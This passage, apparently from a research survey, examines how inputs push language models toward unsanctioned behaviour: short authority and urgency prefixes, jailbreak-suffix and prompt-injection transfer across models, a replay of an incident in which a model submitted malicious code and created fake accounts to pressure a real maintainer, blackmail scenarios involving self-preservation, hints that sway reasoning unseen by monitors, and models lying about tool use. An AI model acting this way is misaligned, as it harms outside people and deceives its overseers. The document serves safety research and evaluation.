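Neither precaution makes the scenarios realistic. The researchers optimized all 11 environments to produce unsanctioned behavior, and models may respond differently in ordinary use. Some models also identified the scenario as a test. Among the Claude 4.5 models, several of the 12 factors changed how often this happened. Goal conflict, for example, multiplied the odds by up to about two. A factor can therefore change behavior partly by making the scenario look more like a test.

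### Short cues about how to read a request

A much smaller change leaves the task alone and adds a few words about its urgency or the authority of the person asking. Jailbreaks often use such cues, but usually combine them with role-play, formatting and other changes, so the effect of the cues alone is hard to measure. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) tested the cues on their own in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*. They wrote 400 task-neutral prefixes of 3 to 19 words, covering 13 strategies such as claiming authority over the model, pleading urgency, and reminding it of past kindness.

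A prefix can't visibly increase compliance with a harmless request that the model would follow anyway. The researchers therefore gave the model two harmless instructions that contradict each other, such as arguing that remote work improves productivity and arguing that remote work reduces productivity. They added the prefix to the second instruction and recorded whether the model followed the first, the second, both or neither. They tested each of 50 such pairs in both orders on five open models. The automated judge's labels matched the researchers' own on all 200 answers they checked by hand.

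With no prefix, the models tried to follow both instructions in 75% to 97% of cases. With a prefix, they followed only the second instruction in 27% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. Any text in that position might draw attention to the second instruction, so a control experiment used nonsense text of similar length. The two Qwen models followed only the second instruction in 42.1% of these control cases. Across the five models, meaningful prefixes raised the rate by 43% to 233% relative to nonsense text.

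The odds ratio depends heavily on the baseline. With no prefix, Qwen3-Next-80B tried to follow both instructions 97% of the time, so it followed only the second at most 3% of the time. With a meaningful prefix, that rate was at least 60%, which gives an odds ratio of at least about 48. With the nonsense text as the baseline, the odds ratio for the Qwen models is only a little over 2. Only this second ratio isolates the effect of the prefix's meaning, because the first also includes the effect of adding any prefix at all.

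The most effective strategies were appeals to reciprocity, claims of authority over the model, and direct commands to give the instruction priority. The least effective were hypothetical framing and claims that other people or AI systems go along with the request. Urgency was in neither group. This order was largely consistent across models, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.84, where 1 means identical rankings. The exact wording also mattered. The ten best prefixes led the model to follow only the second instruction in 74% to 85% of cases, and the ten worst did so in under 11%. A test of "urgency" or "authority" that uses one phrase may therefore measure the effect of that phrase more than the effect of the strategy.

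These rankings may not apply to harmful requests, because Geng and colleagues avoided requests that a model might refuse and measured which of two acceptable instructions takes priority. They think their method underestimates the effect of fiction and other narrative framing, because a generic prefix of a few words can't build a story around the task. This could explain why narrative framing was weak in their study, while a nested fictional scenario was among the more successful jailbreaks in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. They took one answer per prompt at temperature zero, so each rate is a share of prompts, not the elicitation probability of any one prompt.

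### Replaying a real incident

While testing models' hacking skills in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an unusual opportunity to study a serious failure that nobody had written a scenario to produce. The test conditions were deliberately permissive. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models had access to the open internet, and some of their safety filters were off. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

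Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, and it may have honestly believed they were. If so, clear evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this with the replay described earlier, which started just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the history of the work with a summary, and the investigators edited this summary. Some of the 16 edits removed details that the model had cited as signs of a simulation, and others stated that the maintainer was a real person or outside the authorized targets. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access generated the results of the model's actions. The investigators ran each model 25 times at each even number of edits from 0 to 16, or 225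 runs per model.

Mythos 5 still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. Regression to the mean can't explain this result. The investigators had selected the transcript because it contained an attack, so regression would, if anything, have made the behavior milder in the edited runs.

The edits did change what Mythos 5 answered when asked about the situation. With about four edits, it began to answer more than half the time that attacking would be out of scope and harm a real person. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in conditions where they gave this kind of answer. This gap between answers and behavior depended on the question, and was clear for just three models when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real. These results suggest that asking a model about a situation is a poor substitute for observing what it does there.

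The added section telling the model not to attack had a much larger effect than the facts did. The model attacked 25 times in a row without this section, which suggests a true rate of at least 88%, and in 3 of 25 runs with it. If the true rate with the section was about 12%, the instruction divided the odds of an attack by more than 50. It is still worrying that the model sometimes attacked despite the instruction, although the instruction might carry more weight in the system prompt or a user's message, where it would normally appear.

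Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to continue the task. In the runs with all 16 edits, they asked it after every turn whether the maintainer was real, and it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during these 25 runs and found that the new evidence pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, in favor in one, and neither way in six. The bad arguments the investigators cataloged, such as treating signs of AI coding tools as proof of a staged target, all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is fairly persuasive evidence of bias, but it doesn't establish that the bias caused the attacks, because Mythos 5 often attacked without considering real-world harm.

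The replay is limited because it starts after Mythos 5 had already chosen a target, created an account and begun the attack. The same 16 facts might have had more influence before the model took those steps. A rate of 100% from this starting point is also compatible with a much lower rate from the beginning of the task, where only 9 of the 43 original runs involved unsanctioned actions of any kind. The investigators also replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones in every condition, including the one with no edits, so the replay can't measure how much those words contributed to the original attack.

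### Removing a sentence from the reasoning

Researchers can measure where a model commits to an action by restarting it from many points in its reasoning. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) did this with a blackmail scenario that Anthropic researchers had published earlier that year. The model acts as a company's email assistant. It learns from its inbox that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair, and their reasoning often includes statements about the need to survive. A natural interpretation is that these models blackmail the executive to preserve themselves.

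The researchers tested four open reasoning models and collected 20 reasoning traces from each that ended in blackmail. For every sentence in a trace, they kept the text before it and had the model generate 100 new continuations. A judge sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. A trace of 80 sentences would require 8,000 continuations, so the method suits research better than live monitoring.

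The basic measure comes from *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 paper by some of the same researchers:

importance of a sentence = KL( outcomes when a different idea replaces it ‖ outcomes when it stays ).

This is the KL divergence described earlier, so a value of zero means that replacing the sentence made no difference to the outcomes. The baseline is a set of new continuations that keep the sentence, not the original trace. Every original trace ended in blackmail, so comparing against that 100% rate would have made almost every sentence look important, for the same reason that a tuned scenario looks milder after any edit.

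A model may also repeat a removed idea a few sentences later, so removing it once is a weak test of its influence. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly and counted how many attempts it took to remove an idea, which they call its resilience. They then calculated a second version of importance using only the continuations in which the idea never came back.

All types of sentences had similar importance on the basic measure. On the second measure, sentences that formed a plan had a noticeably larger effect, while statements about self-preservation had almost none. The KL divergence for self-preservation statements was about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points for an outcome with a 50% chance. These statements were also the least resilient, disappearing after one to four attempts, and adding more of them to a trace barely changed the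 blackmail rate.

The second measure probably exaggerates importance, because it keeps only continuations where an idea never returns and so selects partly on the outcome. A continuation that never mentions a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever caused the model to drop the plan. This makes the high importance of planning sentences less surprising. It also makes the result for self-preservation more convincing, since its importance was tiny even on this measure.

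The experiment shows that the sentences about survival had little effect. It doesn't rule out an effect of the threat itself, which remained in the emails throughout and could have influenced the model without passing through those sentences. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether current models have a drive for self-preservation. Testing the effect of the threat requires changing the input, as *Propensity Inference* did. Threats had less consistent effects than goals there, which also gives little support to the idea that self-preservation is the main cause of such behavior.

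### Why handwritten sentences can understate an effect

A simpler way to test the influence of reasoning is to write a sentence that expresses doubt, for example, and insert it into the trace. Macar and colleagues compared this with inserting sentences the model itself produced at that point. They had the model generate many possible next sentences and chose those that expressed the intended idea, such as doubt, an ethical concern or an alternative approach. They also tried sentences from other models and from the same model's other traces.

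Sentences that the model had produced in context affected the final decision much more than the other three kinds, whose effects were mostly close to zero. Some of the in-context sentences eliminated blackmail entirely. A tester who used only handwritten sentences might have concluded that doubts and ethical concerns in the reasoning hardly matter.

A language model's only record of a conversation is the text, so it has no separate record of who wrote a sentence. The difference must come from the words and how well they fit the context. An abrupt, general statement of doubt contains little the model can respond to, and the model often continues its previous line of reasoning. A sentence generated in context is more likely to question the specific plan under discussion. The table shows how often the text immediately after an inserted sentence continued as if the sentence were not there.

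| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Same model, in context | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the two decision scenarios, the models ignored sentences generated in context least often. On math problems, they ignored those sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Handwritten insertions therefore don't always understate an effect, so a tester would need to compare the two methods in each domain.

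This may also be relevant to the replay of the AISI incident. The investigators inserted their edits into a summary that otherwise described a promising line of attack, and Mythos 5 sometimes remarked on the contradictions. The same facts might have had more influence if it had discovered them through its own investigation. The comparison is loose because the edits were in the input, not the reasoning. Poor fit also seems unlikely to fully explain why 16 edits had no visible effect, since one added section that contradicted the plan more bluntly stopped most of the attacks.

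### Influence that the reasoning never mentions

An input can also push a model without being explicitly mentioned in the model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues studied this with multiple-choice questions and a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They asked a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each one, they chose a reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

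To separate the effect of the trace from that of the hint, they then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of the trace, and had it finish the answer 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. Any shift toward the hinted answer had to come from the trace, because the hint was gone.

The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the trace rather than jumping at any one sentence. The researchers call this nudged reasoning. They argue that the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and that these biases add up. Consistent with this, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. A monitor that searches the reasoning for one false or suspicious statement could easily miss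 the hint's influence.

Some of the rise was inevitable because every trace ended at the hinted answer. A model that received nearly all of a trace would probably give that answer whatever had caused the reasoning. The result is still informative because the rise was gradual and the model without the hint did not quickly reject the reasoning. A useful control would be to transplant traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If their curves looked the same, the gradual rise would reflect wrong reasoning in general rather than hidden influence. The 40 questions also overstate the usual effect of hints, since the researchers chose questions where the hint worked. In earlier research that they cite, hints failed to change the answer more than 80% of the time.

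Another experiment in *Thought Branches* looked for a similar influence in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B read a résumé for a mid-level technology job and decided whether to offer an interview. The researchers changed only the candidate's name, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. They used eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied, generated 500 reasoning traces for each version, and resampled once from every sentence.

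Single sentences in the model's reasoning had modest effects. A remark that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by up to 7.5 percentage points, and a remark that the candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points for one résumé. The model's remarks depended partly on the candidate's name. Across the eight résumés, differences in these remarks statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between names suggesting a Black woman and names suggesting a white man. That figure comes from a regression, not resampling, and the relationship was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Randomizing the name provides good evidence that it affected the decision, but the evidence that it did so mainly through these remarks is weaker.

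## Whether a push transfers from one model to another

Testers usually measure an input's push on one model or a few, then use the result to predict its effect on others. The prediction can take three forms. The weakest is that the input also raises the odds of the behavior on another model. A stronger one is that inputs rank in the same order of strength on both models. The strongest is that each input's push is the same size on both, which is an assumption of the Rasch model, where each input has a single number for all models.

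The invented rates in this table show that inputs can keep their order while the sizes of their effects change completely.

| Input | Rate on model A | Rate on model B | Odds ratio on A | Odds ratio on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 10% | – | – |
| First | 20% | 11% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Second | 50% | 13% | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| Third | 80% | 16% | 36 | 1.7 |

A tester who measured only model A would rank the three inputs correctly for model B. But if the tester also assumed the odds ratios were the same for both models, the estimate for the third input would be about 21 times too high.

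### Whether the input works on a second model

The idea that one jailbreak can work on almost any model comes largely from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The researchers used an automated search on small open models to find suffixes that weakened refusals, then added them to 388 harmful requests and sent these to commercial models. Compared with sending the plain requests, trying several suffixes on each one raised the success rate from 1.8% to 86.6% on GPT-3.5, from 8.0% to 46.9% on GPT-4, and from 0% to 2.1% on Claude 2. The attack clearly transferred to both GPT models, but it was far from universal even in these results.

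Those rates count a request as a success if any of the suffixes worked, so they resemble an ASR@N. By itself, one suffix tuned on four open models had a success rate of 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 29.1% on GPT-4. It multiplied the odds of success (the odds ratio) by about 49 on GPT-3.5 and 4.7 on GPT-4, so the push was roughly ten times as large on GPT-3.5. The suffixes also ranked differently on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The better of two suffixes tuned on two models did worse than this one on GPT-3.5 (34.3%) but better on GPT-4 (34.5%).

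Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. Among the open models, transfer was inconsistent. Suffixes tuned on the same models as in 2023 had an average gain of zero on versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. Even within the same family, transfer between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B was unreliable in both directions.

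Meade and colleagues subtracted the success rate without the suffix from the rate with it, which measures influence better than the raw rate does. However, they set negative differences to zero, so they could not detect a suffix that made refusal more likely. They also took only one greedy output per request. Models that refuse in their greedy output often comply in some samples, so a gain of zero doesn't rule out a small push. Their results refute the broad claim of universality, but, as they acknowledge, some suffixes might still transfer to these models.

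Transfer can also be much better in one direction than the other. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. It measures transfer as the share of tasks hijacked on one model that are also hijacked on another. Injections that worked on the most robust model mostly worked on less robust ones too, whereas those that worked on DeepSeek-R1, which is less robust, had an average transfer rate of only 39.1%.

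Some of this asymmetry comes from the models' different failure rates. Suppose that attackers can hijack a weak model on 40 of 100 tasks and a robust model on 10. If the two sets of tasks were unrelated, 40% of the robust model's failures would transfer to the weak model, but only 10% of the weak model's failures would transfer to the robust one. Each transfer rate should therefore be compared with the target model's overall failure rate on the same tasks. If the robust model's 10 failures were all among the weak model's 40, the transfer rates would be 100% and 25%, each 2.5 times the target model's overall failure rate. The web-agent study reports roughly this nested pattern, which suggests that the models share weaknesses.

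A large public competition also found both successful and failed transfer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked across several model families. But the organizers also released 95 attacks that succeeded on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models. They chose these attacks because the attacks did not transfer, so the number doesn't measure how common such failures are. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that participants could adapt a strategy that worked on one model to others, which may make transfer look more common than it is.

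Defenders can use transfer even when it is unreliable. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a very small model writes 20 draft replies to a prompt before the prompt reaches a large model. The system blocks the prompt if more than 15% of the drafts are unsafe. The researchers tested jailbreaks written for three large models on six small ones with 125 million to about a billion parameters. Transfer rates varied widely, but jailbreaks often led to at least a few unsafe drafts, while ordinary prompts almost never led to any. Compared with a filter that reads only the prompt, the system reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4%, though this varied greatly between attacks and models. Both accepted 98% of ordinary prompts.

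This is a promising way to filter prompts, but weak evidence that the push itself transferred. Cai and colleagues compared jailbreaks with ordinary instructions, not with plain harmful requests. A small model with little refusal training might answer a harmful request however it is worded, so an unsafe draft would show that the request is harmful, but not that the jailbreak affected the small model.

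### Whether inputs keep their order

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran the most systematic test of order, reported in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 kinds of jailbreak to make 10,329 inputs. For each input, they sampled ten answers from each of 20 open models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. An input's strength on a model was the mean of its ten scores, and the input counted as a success if any score was at least 0.5.

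Taking ten answers for each input matters because the scores varied so much. For nearly one in five inputs, the ten answers included both the lowest and highest possible scores. If an input works half the time on each of two models, a tester who tries it once on the second model has a 50% chance of wrongly concluding that it does not transfer.

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well an input's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. Here, the AUROC is the probability that a random input that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than a random input that failed on the second. They averaged the AUROCs for the two directions.

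They also measured how similarly the two models represent ordinary text. They gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its internal activations at the end of each one. For every instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations. Two models are similar if they tend to agree on these neighbors:

similarity = neighbor pairs found in both models ÷ neighbor pairs found in either model.

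If two models shared 50 of their 100 neighbors for every instruction, their similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33. Similarities above 0.5 were rare.

Strength on one model generally predicted success on the other better when the two models were more similar. No pair with high similarity had a low AUROC, but some pairs with low similarity had high AUROCs, so high similarity is stronger evidence for transfer than low similarity is against it. Angell and colleagues also found that making one model more similar to another increased transfer between them, which suggests that the relationship is at least partly causal.

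The effect of similarity is hard to separate from that of shared origins. The 20 models comprise seven Llama, seven Gemma and six Qwen models, so in 57 of the 190 possible pairs both models come from the same family, and they may share training data and safety training as well as representations. The trend was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these, and three were versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers also chose which layer's activations to compare partly because that layer best predicted transfer, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is. All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current models, especially those that reason before answering.

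The AUROC also mixes the strength of the jailbreak with the difficulty of the request. If there are requests that every model answers easily, they will rank high on both models whichever jailbreak is used. Comparing different jailbreaks of the same request tests whether the jailbreaks themselves keep their order. The AUROC also doesn't measure the size of the scores, so it would stay the same if every strength score on the first model were divided by ten.

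Results from a larger and more varied set of models give some support to the idea that similar models have similar weaknesses. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* measures similarity from the models' answers, so it doesn't need access to their activations. It predicts a model's overall attack success rate from the rates of models that answer similarly. For most categories of prompt, this was more accurate than using the average rate of other models from the same provider. Harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. However, the method doesn't predict which inputs will work best on a given model.

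In a more recent experiment, the order of two sets of attack prompts reversed between models. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tuned both sets on Qwen2.5 14B and sent them to 45 other models. The first set succeeded more often on Qwen2.5 14B (71.6% versus 48.4%), but the second did better on all 45 others. The table gives the results for the commercial models, all released in 2025 or earlier.

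| Models | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | 13.7% to 18.9% | 21.3% to 29.5% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | 23.4% to 28.1% | 35.6% to 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 3 Pro | 28.9% to 38.2% | 43.5% to 56.8% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the first set was overfitted to Qwen2.5 14B, although they did not test this explanation. It is plausible because tuning a prompt on one model selects for whatever works on that model, including quirks that other models lack. Success on the model used for tuning is therefore a poor measure of a prompt's strength on other models. Angell and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using a fixed collection of jailbreaks. The 45 reversals are less conclusive than they sound, because every model received the same prompts and the paper gives no error bars.

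### Whether the push keeps its size

The same experiment lets us roughly compare how large the effect was on different models. For the open models, Wu and colleagues also report how often the attack prompts succeeded before tuning. With those rates as the baseline, the odds ratio measures how much the tuning on Qwen2.5 14B added on each of the other models. The table gives this ratio for five of them, using the first set of prompts.

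| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.6 8B | 10.2% | 57.4% | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12.4% | 43.9% | 5.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 39.6% | 53.5% | 1.8 |
| GLM-4 9B | 34.5% | 29.2% | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 23.8% | 18.8% | 0.7 |

The tuned prompts succeeded at similar rates on OpenChat and Vicuna, but the push from tuning was almost seven times as large on OpenChat because Vicuna already complied with many of the untuned prompts. A tester who compared only the final rates would conclude that tuning had about the same effect on both models.

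The two Llama models differ even more. The tuning helped the smaller one considerably and the larger one little or not at all. With 169 prompts per test, the larger model's fall from 23.8% to 18.8% could easily be chance. But the two models' changes in log-odds differ by about 2.0, with a standard error of roughly 0.4 if the answers are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain that difference.

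This calculation isn't possible for the commercial models because Wu and colleagues do not report those models' rates before tuning. The rates after tuning, 13.7% on Claude Opus 4.5 and 38.2% on Gemini 3 Pro, show that some of the prompts worked, but not how much the tuning contributed or whether it contributed more on Gemini.

### Goals, irrelevant text and social pressure

Most research on transfer concerns jailbreaks, but Järviniemi and colleagues studied other pushes in their experiments with 12 factors in simulated workplaces. They found that irrelevant filler made unsanctioned behavior more common in Anthropic's models and less common in Meta's, and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. For this factor, therefore, even the direction of the effect did not transfer reliably between models.

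After looking at the models individually, Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that the effect of filler varied by model family rather than by capability. When they grouped the 23 models by capability, filler was one of the two factors whose effect changed most consistently from the weakest group to the strongest. But all three Meta models were in the weakest group, and seven of the eight Anthropic models were in the top two, so comparing capability groups partly meant comparing developers.

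Goal instructions and goal conflicts transferred better, since their clear effects nearly always went in the same direction. The size of the effects varied much more, and the effects of goal conflict on the three Claude 4.5 models were too large to fit on the researchers' chart. Much of that size came from the chip-purchase scenario, so the Claude odds ratios can't be assumed to hold for other models, or even for other scenarios. The effects of threats to the model were less consistent in direction, so the evidence that they transfer is weaker.

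The effect of social pressure may depend on the task as much as on the model, so a ranking of appeals that holds across models on one task may not hold on another. In the web-agent study, appeals to consistency and to what other people do worked most widely across models. But when Geng and colleagues tested short prefixes on pairs of conflicting instructions, claims that others go along with the request were among the least effective, and the ranking was similar across five models. The two studies worded their appeals differently, so these results may not conflict. The experiment on hints by Macar and colleagues, described earlier, used only one model, so it can't show whether the influence of hints transfers.

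Inputs that push models away from harmful answers may also transfer better between models that behave similarly. The behavioral-geometry study selected defensive text that worked well on one model and used it on others. Text from the model with the most similar answers worked better than text from a model by the same provider, with a modest advantage of 4.1%.

### Which comparisons are warranted

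An input that works on one model is worth testing on others, but its success is not evidence of how often it will work on them. A failure is even less informative, because an input that has no effect on one model may have a large effect on another. The same applies to new versions of a model. Suffixes did not transfer reliably between two sizes of Llama 2, so a developer should not assume that a pressure measured before an update is unchanged after it.

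Rankings transfer better, at least between similar models and for inputs that nobody tuned on either model. A tester with a limited budget could reasonably use a ranking from one model to decide what to test first on another. Including some low-ranked inputs would also be sensible, because testing only the top-ranked ones could not reveal that the order had changed.

There is little evidence that the size of a push measured on one model holds for another. Showing that an input pushes two models equally hard requires measuring both, each against its own baseline, with the same settings and number of attempts, and with a judge checked on answers from both. A study of many models should report the odds ratio for each one or the spread between them, because an average can hide effects in opposite directions.

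## Whether test results predict behavior after release

Even an accurate measurement of pressure doesn't tell a developer how often a behavior will appear after release, because that also depends on how often the input arises. If f(x) is the share of conversations that consist of input x, and p(x) is the elicitation probability of x, then

deployed rate = sum over all inputs x of f(x) × p(x).

This treats each conversation as one input and one answer. In longer conversations, the input to each answer is everything before it, and the rate is the share of answers that show the behavior.

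Suppose one input produces the behavior 90% of the time but arises once in ten million conversations, while another produces it 0.1% of the time but arises once in a hundred. Over ten million conversations, a developer should expect about one incident from the first input and 100 from the second. A ranking by success rate would still put the first input above the second. The deployed rate can also rise without any change in the model if users start sending more of the inputs that already produce the behavior.

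### Scoring how natural an input is

An automated search that looks only for a high elicitation probability will often find strings of nonsense that no user would type, so f(x) is practically zero. Some research on finding such inputs therefore also scores how natural they are. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that modify a text until it triggers a chosen behavior or internal feature, scores the strength of the effect and the fluency of the text separately. It measures fluency by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that a language model gives each token. Repetitive text has a very low cross-entropy and gibberish a very high one, so the benchmark reports the text with the strongest effect among those with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range chosen to match human writing. On a subset of examples, human ratings of fluency had a correlation of 0.94 with this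 measure. *ContextBench* reports that the leading methods struggled to produce fluent text that also had a strong effect.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, built fluency into the search itself. They trained a model to write prompts that would make a target model produce a given answer y. Its training objective rewards prompts that make y probable, prompts that are probable as ordinary text, and variety among the prompts. If all three terms have equal weight, the ideal prompt writer samples each prompt in proportion to

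p(prompt as text) × p(y | prompt).

This product has the same form as the terms in the deployed rate, so the samples show which prompts probably produced the answer when it appeared. In the example above, the common input would account for 99% of the incidents from the two inputs, despite its very low success rate. However, the first factor here is a language model's probability for the text, not how often users send it, so a fluent sentence can have a high probability even if nobody will ever send it.

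Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, come closer to measuring how often a behavior occurs in real use by searching for categories of queries instead of single prompts. One model writes a description of a category, a second writes queries that fit it, and the target model answers them. A scoring model then rates how badly each answer violates a principle, such as not encouraging illegal behavior, and the search looks for categories with a high average score. Rahn and colleagues trained the two generating models on public collections of real queries and used a filter to steer the search away from queries that openly ask for bad behavior.

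Across seven models and 12 principles, this method found failures with far fewer queries than random sampling of categories. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini recommended illegal weapons when users asked for a list of prison survival items. When asked in Chinese for a timeline of advanced technology over hundreds or thousands of years, Llama 3.1 8B predicted that AI would rule humanity.

Rahn and colleagues explain why frequency matters in much the same terms as the formula above. A category will cause violations after release if it often elicits them and makes up even a small share of traffic, or if it rarely elicits them but makes up a large share. But their category score leaves out frequency. The Llama category combines a language, a format, a subject and a time horizon, and each added condition makes it rarer, so it might contribute little to the deployed rate even though every query in it looks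 natural.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A more direct way to get the frequencies right is to take the inputs from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using a method they call deployment simulation. They sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with an existing model and delete everything after each sampled message. The new model then writes the next response. A grader labels each response for known kinds of misbehavior, and the share of responses with a given label is the forecast for that behavior.

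In terms of the formula, the forecast and the result are

forecast = sum of f_old(x) × p_new(x),

actual rate = sum of f_new(x) × p_new(x).

The forecast should therefore be accurate if users keep sending a similar mix of conversations and the simulation reproduces the conditions in which the new model will run.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out business accounts, API use and conversations with file attachments, so the results cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about the results of a tool.

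Williams and colleagues registered two sets of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. They registered the first on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered the second on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the baseline data, both of which had favored their method. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

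### Comparison with prompts chosen for past failures

Williams and colleagues mainly compared deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that OpenAI reports when it releases a model. These prompts also come from production traffic, but OpenAI chose them because they had caused failures. For each method, the researchers measured how often it correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common. Where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation was right 92% of the time and Challenging Prompts 54%.

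These percentages represent 12 and 7 out of 13 cases, pooled over three releases, and only four of the cases come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecast. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where the prompts produced no failures on any model and so gave no prediction. In the ten cases where both methods predicted a direction, simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. When smaller changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Simulation seems to be better, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest.

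A model can improve greatly on the prompts that earlier models failed while hardly changing on the many other prompts that occasionally cause the same failure. In the non-violent wrongdoing category, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts fell from 7.7% to zero between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the rate in production fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 responses. The researchers had forecast a production rate of 0.7 per 100,000 from the Challenging Prompts results, using the relationship between the two rates for earlier models. The simulation's forecast of 12.0 was much closer.

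### How close the predicted rates were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the three releases was off by a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the successful and failed forecasts for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
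| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the rate tripled, which nobody could have predicted from the previous model's rate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was for a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

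Williams and colleagues also compared their simulation forecasts with the simplest alternative, assuming that every rate will stay the same. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the number of incidents that occurred. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better than that of the no-change assumption (p = 0.66).

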